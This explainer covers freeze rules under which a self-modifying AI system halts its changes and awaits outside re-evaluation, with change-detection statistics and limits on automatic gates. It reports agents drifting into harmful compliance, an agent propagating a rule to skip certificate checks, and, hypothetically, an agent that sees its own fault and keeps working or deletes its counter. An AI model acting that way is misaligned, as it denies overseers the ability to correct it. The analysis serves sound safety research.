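# Freezing an AI System's Self-Modification Until Outsiders Have Re-evaluated It

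## The rule and the problem it answers

A self-modification freeze is a safety rule for AI systems that can change themselves. A system under the rule watches for signs that it has changed so much that earlier tests of its alignment (whether it does what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set) no longer apply. If it finds such signs, it stops changing itself, gives up some of its freedom to act without approval, and waits for people or institutions outside it to test it again. The rule is still mostly a proposal, although a fairly detailed version dates from 2001.

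Suppose a company gives the routine work on its billing system to an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps. Before release, testers check whether the agent leaks customer records and whether it asks permission before touching live data. It passes. Over the next two months, the agent rewrites its own instructions, stores notes on what worked, and writes itself new tools. Nearly all of these several hundred changes speed up some task. The company then learns from the agent's activity log that it has been settling customer disputes and paying refunds through a tool that did not exist during testing. The refunds may all be correct, but nobody has tested how the agent behaves when it uses these tools to pay out money.

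Under the rule, events would then run as follows.

1. Suspicion: the agent finds reason to think that it has left its validated conditions, meaning the version of the system, the settings and the range of use for which testers last examined and accepted its alignment. It does not need proof that anything has gone wrong.
2. Freeze: it makes no further changes to itself. It may also give up some autonomy, for instance by sending every refund to a person for approval.
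3. Report: it tells the people responsible what has changed and why it stopped.
4. External re-evaluation: a party outside the system tests it again, using tests and reaching a verdict that the frozen system can neither write nor influence.
5. Decision: the outside party lets the agent restart as it now is, rolls it back to an earlier accepted version, or retires it.

The agent can start this sequence but cannot finish it, because a decision to lift its own freeze would depend on the judgement that is in doubt.

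### What counts as self-modification

Self-modification here means any lasting change a system makes to what determines its behaviour. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. A reminder to run the tests is a temporary adjustment if it applies only to the current patch, but a self-modification if the agent keeps it in its standing instructions.

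The most familiar target of self-modification is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A system can alter them by choosing its own training examples or by launching a training run on itself. Much of the change in present agents happens in the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model that shape what it does. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how stored memories, skills and workflows carry the influence of an earlier observation into later, unrelated work while the weights stay the same. A system may also help to train its successor. The running system need not change in that case, but people will be using a different system next year, and tests of the current one don't cover it.

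Changes also differ in how far their effects reach, and Pu and colleagues have a notation for this. They write $h$ for the policy, the whole working system that performs tasks; $B$ for the choices that govern how the policy learns, such as which examples it trains on; and $\mathcal{U}$ for the procedure that revises those choices. One cycle of improvement then has two steps, with each arrow running from what goes in to what comes out:

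$$\mathcal{A}_{B_t} : (h_t, E_{t+1}) \longmapsto h_{t+1}$$

$$\mathcal{U}_t : (B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1}) \longmapsto (B_{t+1}, \mathcal{U}_{t+1})$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process, $E$ is new experience and $F$ is feedback on how earlier attempts went. The coding agent that adds "run the tests" to its prompt has changed $h$. If it instead changes the rule that selects its training examples, so that more of them show corrected mistakes, it has changed $B$, and every later policy will learn differently. It could also rewrite the procedure by which it adjusts such rules, say by replacing one adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. That changes $\mathcal{U}$. The survey reserves the term recursive self-improvement for systems that revise this last procedure and then use the revised version. More loosely, the term covers any loop in which AI systems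 help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

A change to $\mathcal{U}$ is the hardest for a tester to deal with, because the agent's behaviour on the day of the test may look the same as before even though the source of its future changes is different. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) includes this kind of change in its formal model, even though the weights stay fixed. In its main setting, the current agent writes its own modifications, so each update also replaces the agent that will write the next one.

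By 2026, lasting changes to an AI system's memory and tools were already ordinary, but the closed loop did not yet exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated from its internal work records that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. In Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that current systems cannot yet build their successors independently, though they might in the near future.

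### Why an old test result stops being evidence

Testers observe a sample of a system's behaviour and infer how it will behave later. The inference assumes that the same system will be doing the behaving. For an agent with a memory, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write its output as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the task, and $M(x)$ for whatever the agent retrieves from memory to help with that task. Testers who examined the agent with an empty memory learned about $\pi_\theta(x)$. Six months later $\theta$ may be identical to the last digit, and the function that turns tasks into actions is still a different one.

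Zhao and colleagues measured this by letting seven language models each build up a memory from harmless tasks only, then giving them harmful requests and recording the share they carried out. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. Rates rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, although some increases were small (Qwen3-8B went from 56.6% to 58.4% on one of them). When the memory kept growing during use, the rates climbed early and no model returned to its starting level.

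A longer prompt can degrade a model by itself, so the researchers ran a control in which they removed the memories and padded the instructions to the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful BrowserART requests, compared with 51% with the memories in place. The researchers' explanation is that memories of completed tasks contain plenty about how to proceed and very little about when to decline. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the size of the effect may well differ in newer ones, but a system can still drift out of its tested range through changes that all look innocent.

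Other groups report larger shifts. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent carried out 0.6% of harmful requests before it accumulated memories and 20.6% afterwards. The same paper describes an agent whose safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have found no problem. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) collects reports of safety declining through changes to models, memories, tools and workflows, nearly all of them from text and code. In its one case of an agent that works on screens, SEAgent, unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey treats it as an open question whether a self-improving loop can preserve a safety property over many cycles without human input. The freeze rule does not depend on the answer, because it requires people to re-evaluate the system before it modifies itself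 further.

A self-modifying system can also stay faulty after the cause of the fault is gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept producing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. An evaluator who inspected only the latest round would have seen the faulty system but not the tasks that caused the fault.

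An old test does not become worthless after the first edit. Most changes to a memory file don't affect safety, and a system that froze at each of them would do no work, so any usable rule has to allow some drift and some false alarms. But *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that developers' safety frameworks currently call for reassessment largely after training events, such as a finished training run or a jump in computing power used. An agent that rewrites its own tools between these events can become more capable without triggering a reassessment. The paper distinguishes a loop that only takes more samples from the same model, which has a fixed ceiling, from a loop that rewrites its tools or its way of breaking down tasks, which does not. The best argument for having the system itself raise the alarm seems to be that, unlike the evaluators, it is present for every change.

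### What a freeze is not

A freeze is easier to call than a shutdown because the system can keep working. A frozen billing agent can go on sending invoices with the methods its testers approved, but its development stops and it loses any powers the freeze withdraws. An operator who knows that a false alarm will not halt the business also has less reason to disable the alarm. The drawback is that a freeze leaves a suspect system running.

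Refusing a task is narrower still. An agent that declines to pay a doubtful refund has judged that refund, and it may go back to rewriting its tools a minute later. A freeze is based on a judgement about the agent itself, so it applies even if every request in the queue is harmless.

When reading the evidence, it matters most who stops the work. In a self-initiated freeze the AI system acts on its own suspicion, while in a developer-ordered pause the company that runs the system halts training, testing or use. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a developer-ordered scheme in which a developer pauses certain research and development whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers are told. The model has no part in the decision. The same was true when Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from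 November 2026 to January 2027. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident lay behind the delay. At the same time, the company adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on later ones, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

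Nearly all the practical experience of 2026 comes from pauses that developers ordered. It shows that a company can stop work and start it again under commercial pressure, but it provides very little evidence about whether a system that has changed would notice the change and stop. That depends on the system's corrigibility (its disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown without resisting) and its ability to detect its own drift.

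### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky (2001) proposed the idea before any system could have applied it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he called it "controlled ascent" and glossed it as "Slow down and ask for directions." He was concerned about a hard takeoff, in which a self-improving program goes from modest ability to far beyond the human level in a very short time. When that becomes possible depends on computing power and the program's skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much work the programmers have done on its values. He therefore argued that the program should hold off while the programmers catch up.

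The simplest form is a counter. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, separate code pages the programmers and halts the program. Yudkowsky wanted the code to check the count at every improvement, because a great deal can happen in an hour. He then offered a more general version that counts improvements made without validation, over any length of time. Programmers validate by pressing a button that means, roughly, that they have been watching and the program still looked fine half an hour ago. If they keep pressing it, the program can run at full speed. They can also all leave for two weeks, since only 14,000 improvements accumulate in that time at the normal rate, and the program slows down and waits for them only if the count passes 50,000. This second counter comes close to the idea of validated conditions, since it measures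 distance from the last version that a person approved.

At first the alarm saved the program's state and shut it down. Yudkowsky thought this too extreme, "verging on the adversarial", and replaced it with a staged response. At 10,000 unvalidated improvements, the programmers might get an early notice. At 50,000, the program stops pursuing self-improvement but keeps running, because he thought the programmers would need its help to fix the problem. Some learning may continue automatically, so the program saves its state and shuts down if the count reaches 51,000. Systems of middling intelligence also have a hard-coded shutdown at 51,050.

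For more advanced systems, the counter is not enough. A program that can read its own source code might delete the counter as a bug, or notice that something has switched off its self-improvement and object. Yudkowsky concluded that the program must want to stop because it accepts that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may make its future self less benevolent. In his illustrative numbers, another step of long-term growth is normally worth +1,000 to the program, but −100 past the first boundary and −10,000 past the second. Only further steps lose their value, so the program does not start undoing improvements it has already made. It calls the programmers, and it should not act on a prediction of their answer in place of the answer itself. It should also report improvements that the counter missed.

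Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift. It would miss a sudden jump in the quality of improvements, as well as a program that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements, and he expected almost none of its alerts to signal a real takeoff. He also saw that a program able to understand fully why it should stop might already be sound enough not to need stopping. He replied that a program needs less understanding to accept a justified request to slow down than to work out the reason on its own. The modern rule differs from his mainly in how the freeze ends. He had the program's own programmers look it over and press a button, whereas external re-evaluation requires new tests by a party the system cannot influence.

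Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a version imposed from outside, which he calls tripwires. These are diagnostic tests that run on a system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they detect signs of danger. Tripwires do not require the system's cooperation, but they can detect only what their designers thought to measure.

Yudkowsky later aimed at something stronger than either. His blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the desired case as an AI that never makes a change that could alter its values, with a guarantee that holds through a billion successive modifications. Such an AI would have little need for a freeze. Nobody knows how to give that guarantee for the large language models of 2026, so the remaining option is to stop and ask.

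## When to freeze: baseline, threshold and false alarms

Yudkowsky's counter stopped a program after a set number of unapproved improvements, regardless of what they did. A rule that responds to the system's behaviour needs a baseline, the version the monitor compares the system with, and a threshold, the amount of evidence that triggers a freeze. A badly chosen baseline hides slow drift, and a threshold set too low keeps the system frozen most of the time.

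### Choosing the baseline

Comparing each version with the one just before it is easiest, but it can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the billing agent takes a safety test after every update, and the rule flags any version that scores more than 2% below its predecessor. If each update lowers the score by 0.5%, the rule never flags one, yet after 50 updates the score has fallen to $0.995^{50} \approx 0.78$ of its original value. A rule that compares each version with the last one outsiders evaluated would flag the fifth update, when the total loss reaches about 2.5%.

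Drug regulators know this pattern as bio-creep. A trial may only need to show that a new drug is no worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this process for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and allowed a margin of 5 percentage points on each. In one simulation, every proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. Under a policy that tested each proposal against the last approved version, both measures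 fell from about 0.79 to about 0.72. Under policies that required each proposal to pass the comparison with every previously approved version, they finished at about 0.78.

Keeping the first version as the permanent baseline lets a system lose some of its later gains and still pass. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between stretches of decline and improvement. The first version scored only 0.70, so it soon became a low bar. The policy that compared proposals only with that version lost part of the gains and ended at 0.75, while the policy that compared them with all approved versions ended at 0.80. Comparison with only the latest version also reached 0.80 here, but it can miss a decline made up of losses that are each too small for a single test to detect.

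For a freeze rule, the baseline should therefore be the last version that an outside party evaluated and accepted, and it should move only when that party accepts a new one. Creep can still happen, but more slowly. If the evaluators accept anything scoring within 2% of the last accepted version, ten re-evaluations could leave the system with 82% of its original score, so they too should look back at all the versions they have accepted. Feng and colleagues found that even their best policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts might fully review the system every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

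An old score also goes out of date when the work changes. In the simulation where conditions shifted so much that good versions repeatedly became bad and bad ones good, the policy that checked all approved versions ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, while the first version, left unchanged, scored 0.77. Keeping a runnable copy of the accepted version and testing it and the modified version on current tasks helps, but doesn't solve the problem if the tasks change again.

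The baseline also has to predate the drift, and it may not if an agent treats its first weeks of use as normal. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran 100-turn dialogues in which three language models had to track quantities such as budgets and stock. With the full conversation in view, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. The main monitoring setup averaged each quality measure over 20 turns, so most of the fall was over before the monitor had its first complete reading. A monitor on a self-modifying agent can start too late in the same way, although a growing conversation is not a lasting self-modification and models such as GPT-4o-mini are old.

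### The decision rule

A measured difference from the baseline does not settle whether a freeze is worth its cost. A simple rule is to freeze when

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

where

- $p$ is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the system has undergone a harmful change since the baseline;
- $r$ is the chance that external re-evaluation finds the change, if there is one;
- $L$ is the loss from letting the system continue with the harmful change until someone discovers it by other means;
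- $C$ is the cost of the freeze, including lost work, delayed improvements and the testers' time.

A freeze prevents the loss only if the change is harmful and the testers find the fault, so its expected benefit is $prL$. If the testers miss the fault, the company has incurred $C$ and the system restarts with the fault and a new approval. A freeze is therefore justified when $prL > C$, which means the probability $p$ must exceed the threshold $C/(rL)$.

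$C$ is the easiest of the four to estimate, since a company knows roughly what a day of the agent's work is worth and what a round of testing costs. Testers can estimate $r$ by planting known faults and counting how many they find, although planted faults are probably easier to find than faults nobody imagined. The probability $p$ depends on how often updates turn out harmful, and harmful updates may be so rare that a developer has seen only two or three. $L$ is usually the hardest to estimate. A company can put a price on wrong refunds, but the loss from a change that passes into later versions and other systems could be very large, and two careful people's estimates of it might differ by a factor of a hundred.

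The rule can still be useful when the estimates are this rough, because it requires only the ratio of $L$ to $C$, not their separate values. People who cannot agree on $L$ may agree that it is at least 50 times $C$, and if $r$ is 0.8, they should then freeze whenever $p$ is above 2.5%. The rule also supports a graded response like Yudkowsky's. A one-hour halt for a second automatic check has a small $C$, so weak evidence justifies it, while a two-week freeze needs stronger evidence. If the system supplies the estimate of $p$ itself, the rule is reliable only if the system reports its own state truthfully.

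### How often the alarm is wrong

Suppose the billing agent makes 100 updates a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which means one harmful update every 100 days. A detector examines each update, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That sounds like an excellent detector. Out of a million updates, however, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 95 of them, while it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged update is harmful is

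$$p = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.087$$

so only about 9% of the alarms are real. The flag has raised the probability of harm more than 800-fold, but from a very low starting point.

If re-evaluation finds 80% of harmful changes, a freeze on such an alarm is worthwhile only when $L$ is more than about 14 times $C$, since $1/(0.087 \times 0.8) \approx 14$. A freeze that costs the company 20,000 dollars would have to guard against a loss of nearly 290,000 dollars. Many harmful changes could cost more than that. For a system with wide powers, $L$ may be thousands of times $C$, and it would then be right to freeze even though nine in ten alarms are false.

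At 100 updates a day, however, a false alarm comes about every 10 days that the agent is active (free to modify itself). If each false alarm leads to a 14-day freeze, the agent is active for 10 days out of every 24, or 42% of the time. Real alarms lower the figure a little further. A company might accept this if it believed that $L$ was enormous, but more likely somebody would switch the detector off.

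To limit the time lost to false freezes to 5%, the agent needs 266 active days between 14-day freezes. That is 26,600 updates, so the false-alarm rate has to drop from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 26,600. Alternatively, the rate can stay at 1 in 1,000 if each freeze ends within about 13 hours. Whether that is possible depends on how quickly outsiders can test the system.

A higher threshold also makes the detector miss more harmful updates. Suppose the detector gives every update a score, and the scores of harmless and harmful updates follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Catching 95% of harmful updates at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires the two means to be 4.7 standard deviations apart. If the company raises the threshold until only 1 harmless update in 26,600 crosses it, the same detector catches 78% of the harmful ones. It then misses one roughly every 450 active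 days, compared with one every 2,000 days before. In return, two thirds of the alarms are real, and a freeze is worthwhile once $L$ is about twice $C$.

Even this calculation may overstate the detector's accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) cites measurements on three systems in which safe and unsafe modifications lay less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. With so much overlap, no threshold on the score comes close to the figures in the example.

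Developers would also have trouble checking that they had reached the stricter rate. By a common rule of thumb, if no false alarm occurs in $n$ trials, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). To show a rate below 1 in 26,600, developers would have to run the detector on about 80,000 updates known to be harmless without a false alarm, and this agent would take more than two years to produce that many.

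Real experiments have used far less data. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses a self-improvement loop with an automatic stop. The language model Qwen3-8B reworks a task for up to 20 cycles while a "Goal Drift Index" tracks changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of its output, and the loop halts if the index passes 0.44. The paper sets its thresholds from 18 tasks with three cycles each, or 54 observations, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%.

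The index may also have measured the wrong thing. Across 63 tasks that test truthfulness, separate checks recorded 170 breaches of the constraints on the model's answers, more than half of them fabrications, but the average index for those tasks was 0.354, well below the threshold. That mismatch is a reason to combine several kinds of alarm. The paper is weak evidence in general, since it reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

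### Adding up weak evidence

The detector in the example evaluates each update separately, without using earlier readings. But a harmful update usually changes behaviour lastingly, so the evidence grows with every later reading. Statisticians have studied how to use such evidence since the 1950s, originally for quality control in factories. The field is called sequential change detection, and its best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954.

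Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the method as follows. A monitor takes a reading $x$ at each step. Readings follow a distribution $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ after it. The log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell(x) = \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

is positive when the reading fits the changed system better and negative when it fits the unchanged one better. CUSUM keeps a running sum of these values and resets it to zero whenever it would go negative:

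$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\}$$

It raises the alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Without the floor at zero, a year of good behaviour would push the sum far below zero, and if the system then became harmful, the alarm would be delayed while the sum climbed back up.

For the billing agent, a monitor could replay a set of refund cases after every update and score how often the agent skips a required approval. Suppose the monitor scales the score so that the accepted version averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a harmful change raises the average to 0.45. Then $\ell(x)$ is close to $0.45x - 0.1$. A reading of 0 lowers the sum by 0.1, and a reading of 1 raises it by 0.35. Before a harmful change, the steps average −0.1 and the sum keeps returning to zero. After the change, they average +0.1 and the sum rises.

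That average gain of 0.1 is the information gained per update. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between $f_1$ and $f_0$, and its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. It also fixes the speed of detection. The average number of updates between false alarms, $A$, is known as the average run length. A threshold of $b = \ln A$ is enough to secure it, and the expected delay between the harmful change and the alarm is then roughly

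$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln A}{D}$$

The approximation improves as false alarms become rarer. For the two false-alarm rates in the example, it gives these delays:

| Information per update | One false alarm per 1,000 updates | One false alarm per 26,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 69 updates | 102 updates |
| 0.005 nats | about 1,400 updates | about 2,000 updates |

At 0.1 nats per update, the delay at the stricter setting is therefore about 100 updates, or one day of the agent's work, only a third of a day more than at the looser setting. This trade-off is much better than the earlier detector's, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Small changes take much longer to detect. The lower row corresponds to a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which Xie and colleagues use as an example of a change too small to see in the raw readings.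 At the stricter setting, the agent would run with a harmful change of this size for about 20 days and make 2,000 more updates on top of it.

No other statistic can do much better than CUSUM under the same assumptions. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 comparison of all procedures with at least a given run length by their worst-case expected delay. He showed that CUSUM approaches the lowest possible delay as the run length grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that measure when both distributions are known. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) starts from his result.

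A related method by Albert Shiryaev connects directly with the decision rule, since it tracks $p$ itself. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the next update is harmful, here 1 in 10,000. The update is simplest in terms of the odds of a harmful change, $O = p/(1-p)$. At each step, the monitor first raises the odds a little to allow for a new change, and then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the new reading:

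$$O_{\text{new}} = \frac{O_{\text{old}} + \rho}{1 - \rho} \times \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Shiryaev's method raises an alarm when $p$ crosses a fixed level. If that level is $C/(rL)$, the method is the freeze rule above with a running estimate of $p$ instead of a guess. With $r = 0.8$ and $L = 100C$, the level is 1.25%. Unlike CUSUM, the method needs an estimate of $\rho$.

### Where self-modifying systems break the assumptions

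The standard theory assumes that the monitor knows both distributions, that readings are independent, and that the system changes once, abruptly and permanently. None of these assumptions fits a self-modifying agent well.

Harmless updates change the readings too. An agent that has become faster and more thorough no longer behaves like the accepted version, so there is no single $f_0$ to compare it with. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* extends the theory to cases where normal behaviour is known only to lie within a set of possibilities. The information per reading is then the distance from the harmful distribution to the nearest member of the set. A wider range of permitted behaviour therefore slows detection, although a self-modifying agent is useful because its developers permit a wide range.

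The harmful distribution $f_1$ is even less certain, because nobody knows in advance what the harmful update will do. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives some idea of how much a wrong guess can delay detection. Its monitors check a language model's output one token (a word or part of one) at a time to detect when the model starts making things up. A CUSUM built on an ill-fitting normal distribution took 41 tokens to respond. A version that learned its statistic from data took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, and the theoretical minimum was 1.3. Xie and colleagues describe methods that search over many possible forms of $f_1$ at once, but most of these cannot use a simple running sum and need far more computation.

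Drift may also have no clear starting point. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes gradual departures from intended behaviour over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any one step. CUSUM handles small shifts better than a one-update detector, but at the start of a slow drift the difference from $f_0$ is close to zero, so each update provides little information. Readings from an agent with a memory are also not independent, because its earlier mistakes affect its later work. CUSUM can allow for this dependence if someone can model it.

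The lack of a reliable warning signal may be the biggest practical problem. Şenol tested five standard detectors, including CUSUM, on several measures of reasoning quality, and none gave reliable early warning across models. As accuracy collapsed, logical coherence fell far less and repeated answers became more similar. A model that has settled on a wrong stock figure will keep reasoning fluently and consistently from it. The simulations also indicated that a single 100-turn dialogue can reveal only a very large drop, so the detectors failed partly because they had too little data. Replacing the conversation with a verified summary of the current state kept accuracy more than 0.5 higher.

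Results from medicine are more encouraging. *KAISEN* (2026), a toolkit for auditing models that predict patients' risks, includes a drift monitor that its developers tested on 48 artificial shifts. When they raised the alarm threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations, the average time between false alarms rose from 10 windows of 1,200 patients to 52, and the monitor still caught 38 of the shifts, down from 41. However, the number of patients a degraded model scored before the alarm nearly doubled, from about 1,800 to 3,400. That is somewhat more than the rise of about 70% that the logarithmic formula predicts.

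In the same experiment, a single threshold was too sensitive for one patient cohort and not sensitive enough for another. At the middle setting of 6 standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. A threshold that suits one version of an agent could easily be wrong for the next, in which case developers would need to recalibrate the alarm whenever outsiders accept a new baseline. All these error rates assume that nobody is setting off the alarm on purpose.

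### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Better data and better signals would reduce the errors, but two theoretical results suggest that some would remain. Both results concern automatic gates, which are programs that accept or reject each proposed update. The detector in a freeze rule is such a gate, except that a rejection leads to outside testing.

Scrivens derives a statistical limit. Write $\delta_n$ for the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe update at step $n$, and $\text{TPR}_n$ for the chance that it accepts a safe one. If safe and unsafe updates overlap on whatever the gate measures, then

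$$\text{TPR}_n \leq K\,\delta_n^{\,\beta}$$

where $K$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap and $\beta$ is less than 1. To keep the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite over an endless run, $\delta_n$ has to shrink towards zero, and the bound then drags down the acceptance of good updates as well. If $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^2$, for example, the system accepts only a finite number of improvements and then stops improving.

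In the version of the result for finite runs, a gate reviews a million updates and may accept one unsafe update on average. If safe and unsafe updates lie one standard deviation apart, the best possible gate that can't prove safety accepts about 87 improvements. A gate that could prove safety would accept about 500,000.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main theorem assumes that the mix of safe and unsafe updates stays constant. It covers only changes to a model's weights, so it does not directly apply to an agent that rewrites its prompts and tools. For certain slowly shrinking $\delta_n$, the endless-run result fails, though the finite limit still holds. Proof-based gates avoid the limit, but so far only on a small scale. Scrivens demonstrates one on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The gate accepted 35% of safe updates and no unsafe ones, provided that certain estimated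 constants were right.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate can be both sound and complete, even with perfect data. A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. The gate $V(a, q)$ looks at the current agent $a$ and a candidate $q$, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. Agents are treated as programs. In the simplest case, an agent scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

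The proof builds a candidate that defeats the gate. Take a current agent with a score of 0, and suppose that a sound and complete gate exists. The candidate $q$ contains a copy of the gate, runs it on itself, and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(a,q) = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } V(a,q) = 0 \end{cases}$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0, so $q$ is not an improvement and the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1, so $q$ is an improvement and the gate is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

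The usual repairs do not fix this. A gate that only has to find one improvement among the candidates, instead of judging them all, still fails because the process that generates the candidates can use the same construction. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time also fails, because a deterministic program could work through every sequence of coin flips and follow the majority. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the fatal candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and an agent that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict the gate.

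As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem for a single gate is close to one that Henry Rice published in 1953, on the impossibility of using a program to decide what other programs will do. It is also a worst-case result, showing that a bad candidate exists for every gate but not how often a real agent would propose one. A gate can still provide either guarantee alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound. So is a more useful gate that accepts an update only with a proof of improvement, although it misses infinitely many real improvements. A freeze rule involves a similar choice, allowing false alarms so that fewer harmful changes get through. Outside testers must then distinguish the false alarms from the harmful changes.

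Both guarantees hold again once the evaluation has limits. Suppose the gate considers a limited number of candidates, runs each for at most $T$ steps, and counts only answers that arrive in time. It can then test every candidate and return an improvement whenever the list contains one. The self-defeating candidate no longer works because it runs the gate inside itself, and the gate's whole search takes more than $T$ steps, so the candidate cannot finish in time. They are guarantees only about the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls.

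Moser and colleagues show this with a short chain of updates. In their example, an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its time-limited score is 0. The first update makes one task fast and breaks another, which raises the time-limited score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, the time-limited score, which is the one the gate measures, has risen to 5, while the true score has halved. The agent did not intend to deceive anyone, and a better baseline would not have helped, because each version beats every earlier one on the time-limited score.

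A test with a longer time limit would expose the loss at once. The paper therefore recommends keeping routine checks short and occasionally running evaluations with more generous limits. It leaves open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of those evaluations.

The theorem applies only to gates that are programs. It does not cover a gate that consults a person, so external re-evaluation could succeed where an automatic gate must fail. People may still misjudge the candidate, so $r$ in the decision rule must be measured.

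## Whether a changed system will notice and stop

In a self-initiated freeze, the monitor is part of the changing system, whereas the detection methods above assume a fixed monitor. The billing agent reads its own logs, judges whether it has left its validated conditions and decides whether to stop, using weights, prompts and memory that its updates may have altered. The change that makes a freeze necessary may therefore also have made the agent less able to notice it or less willing to stop.

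### Three kinds of damage

Suppose an update leads the billing agent to pay refunds without approval. If the update changed only the refund tool, the agent's checks and its instruction to freeze still work. The agent replays its refund cases, finds that approvals are missing, and stops. In this case the rule works as intended, though the checks can make errors, as any detector can.

The update may also have damaged the detector. Perhaps the agent shortened its set of tests to save time and dropped those that need an approval. Or perhaps it stored a note that approvals are a formality for regular customers, and no longer counts a missing one as a fault. Such an agent is still willing to freeze but doesn't see a reason to. The rule still has some value, because the agent will obey if somebody else orders the freeze. Until then, the agent sincerely reports that all is well, and people who rely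 on the report may look less closely than they would have without it.

In the worst case, the agent detects the missing approvals and carries on. It may have learned from hundreds of completed tasks to put finishing first. It may also reason that 400 customers are waiting and that the alarm is probably false, as it often will be. The rule then achieves nothing by itself. The alarm is useful only if it goes into a log that the agent cannot edit and somebody reads.

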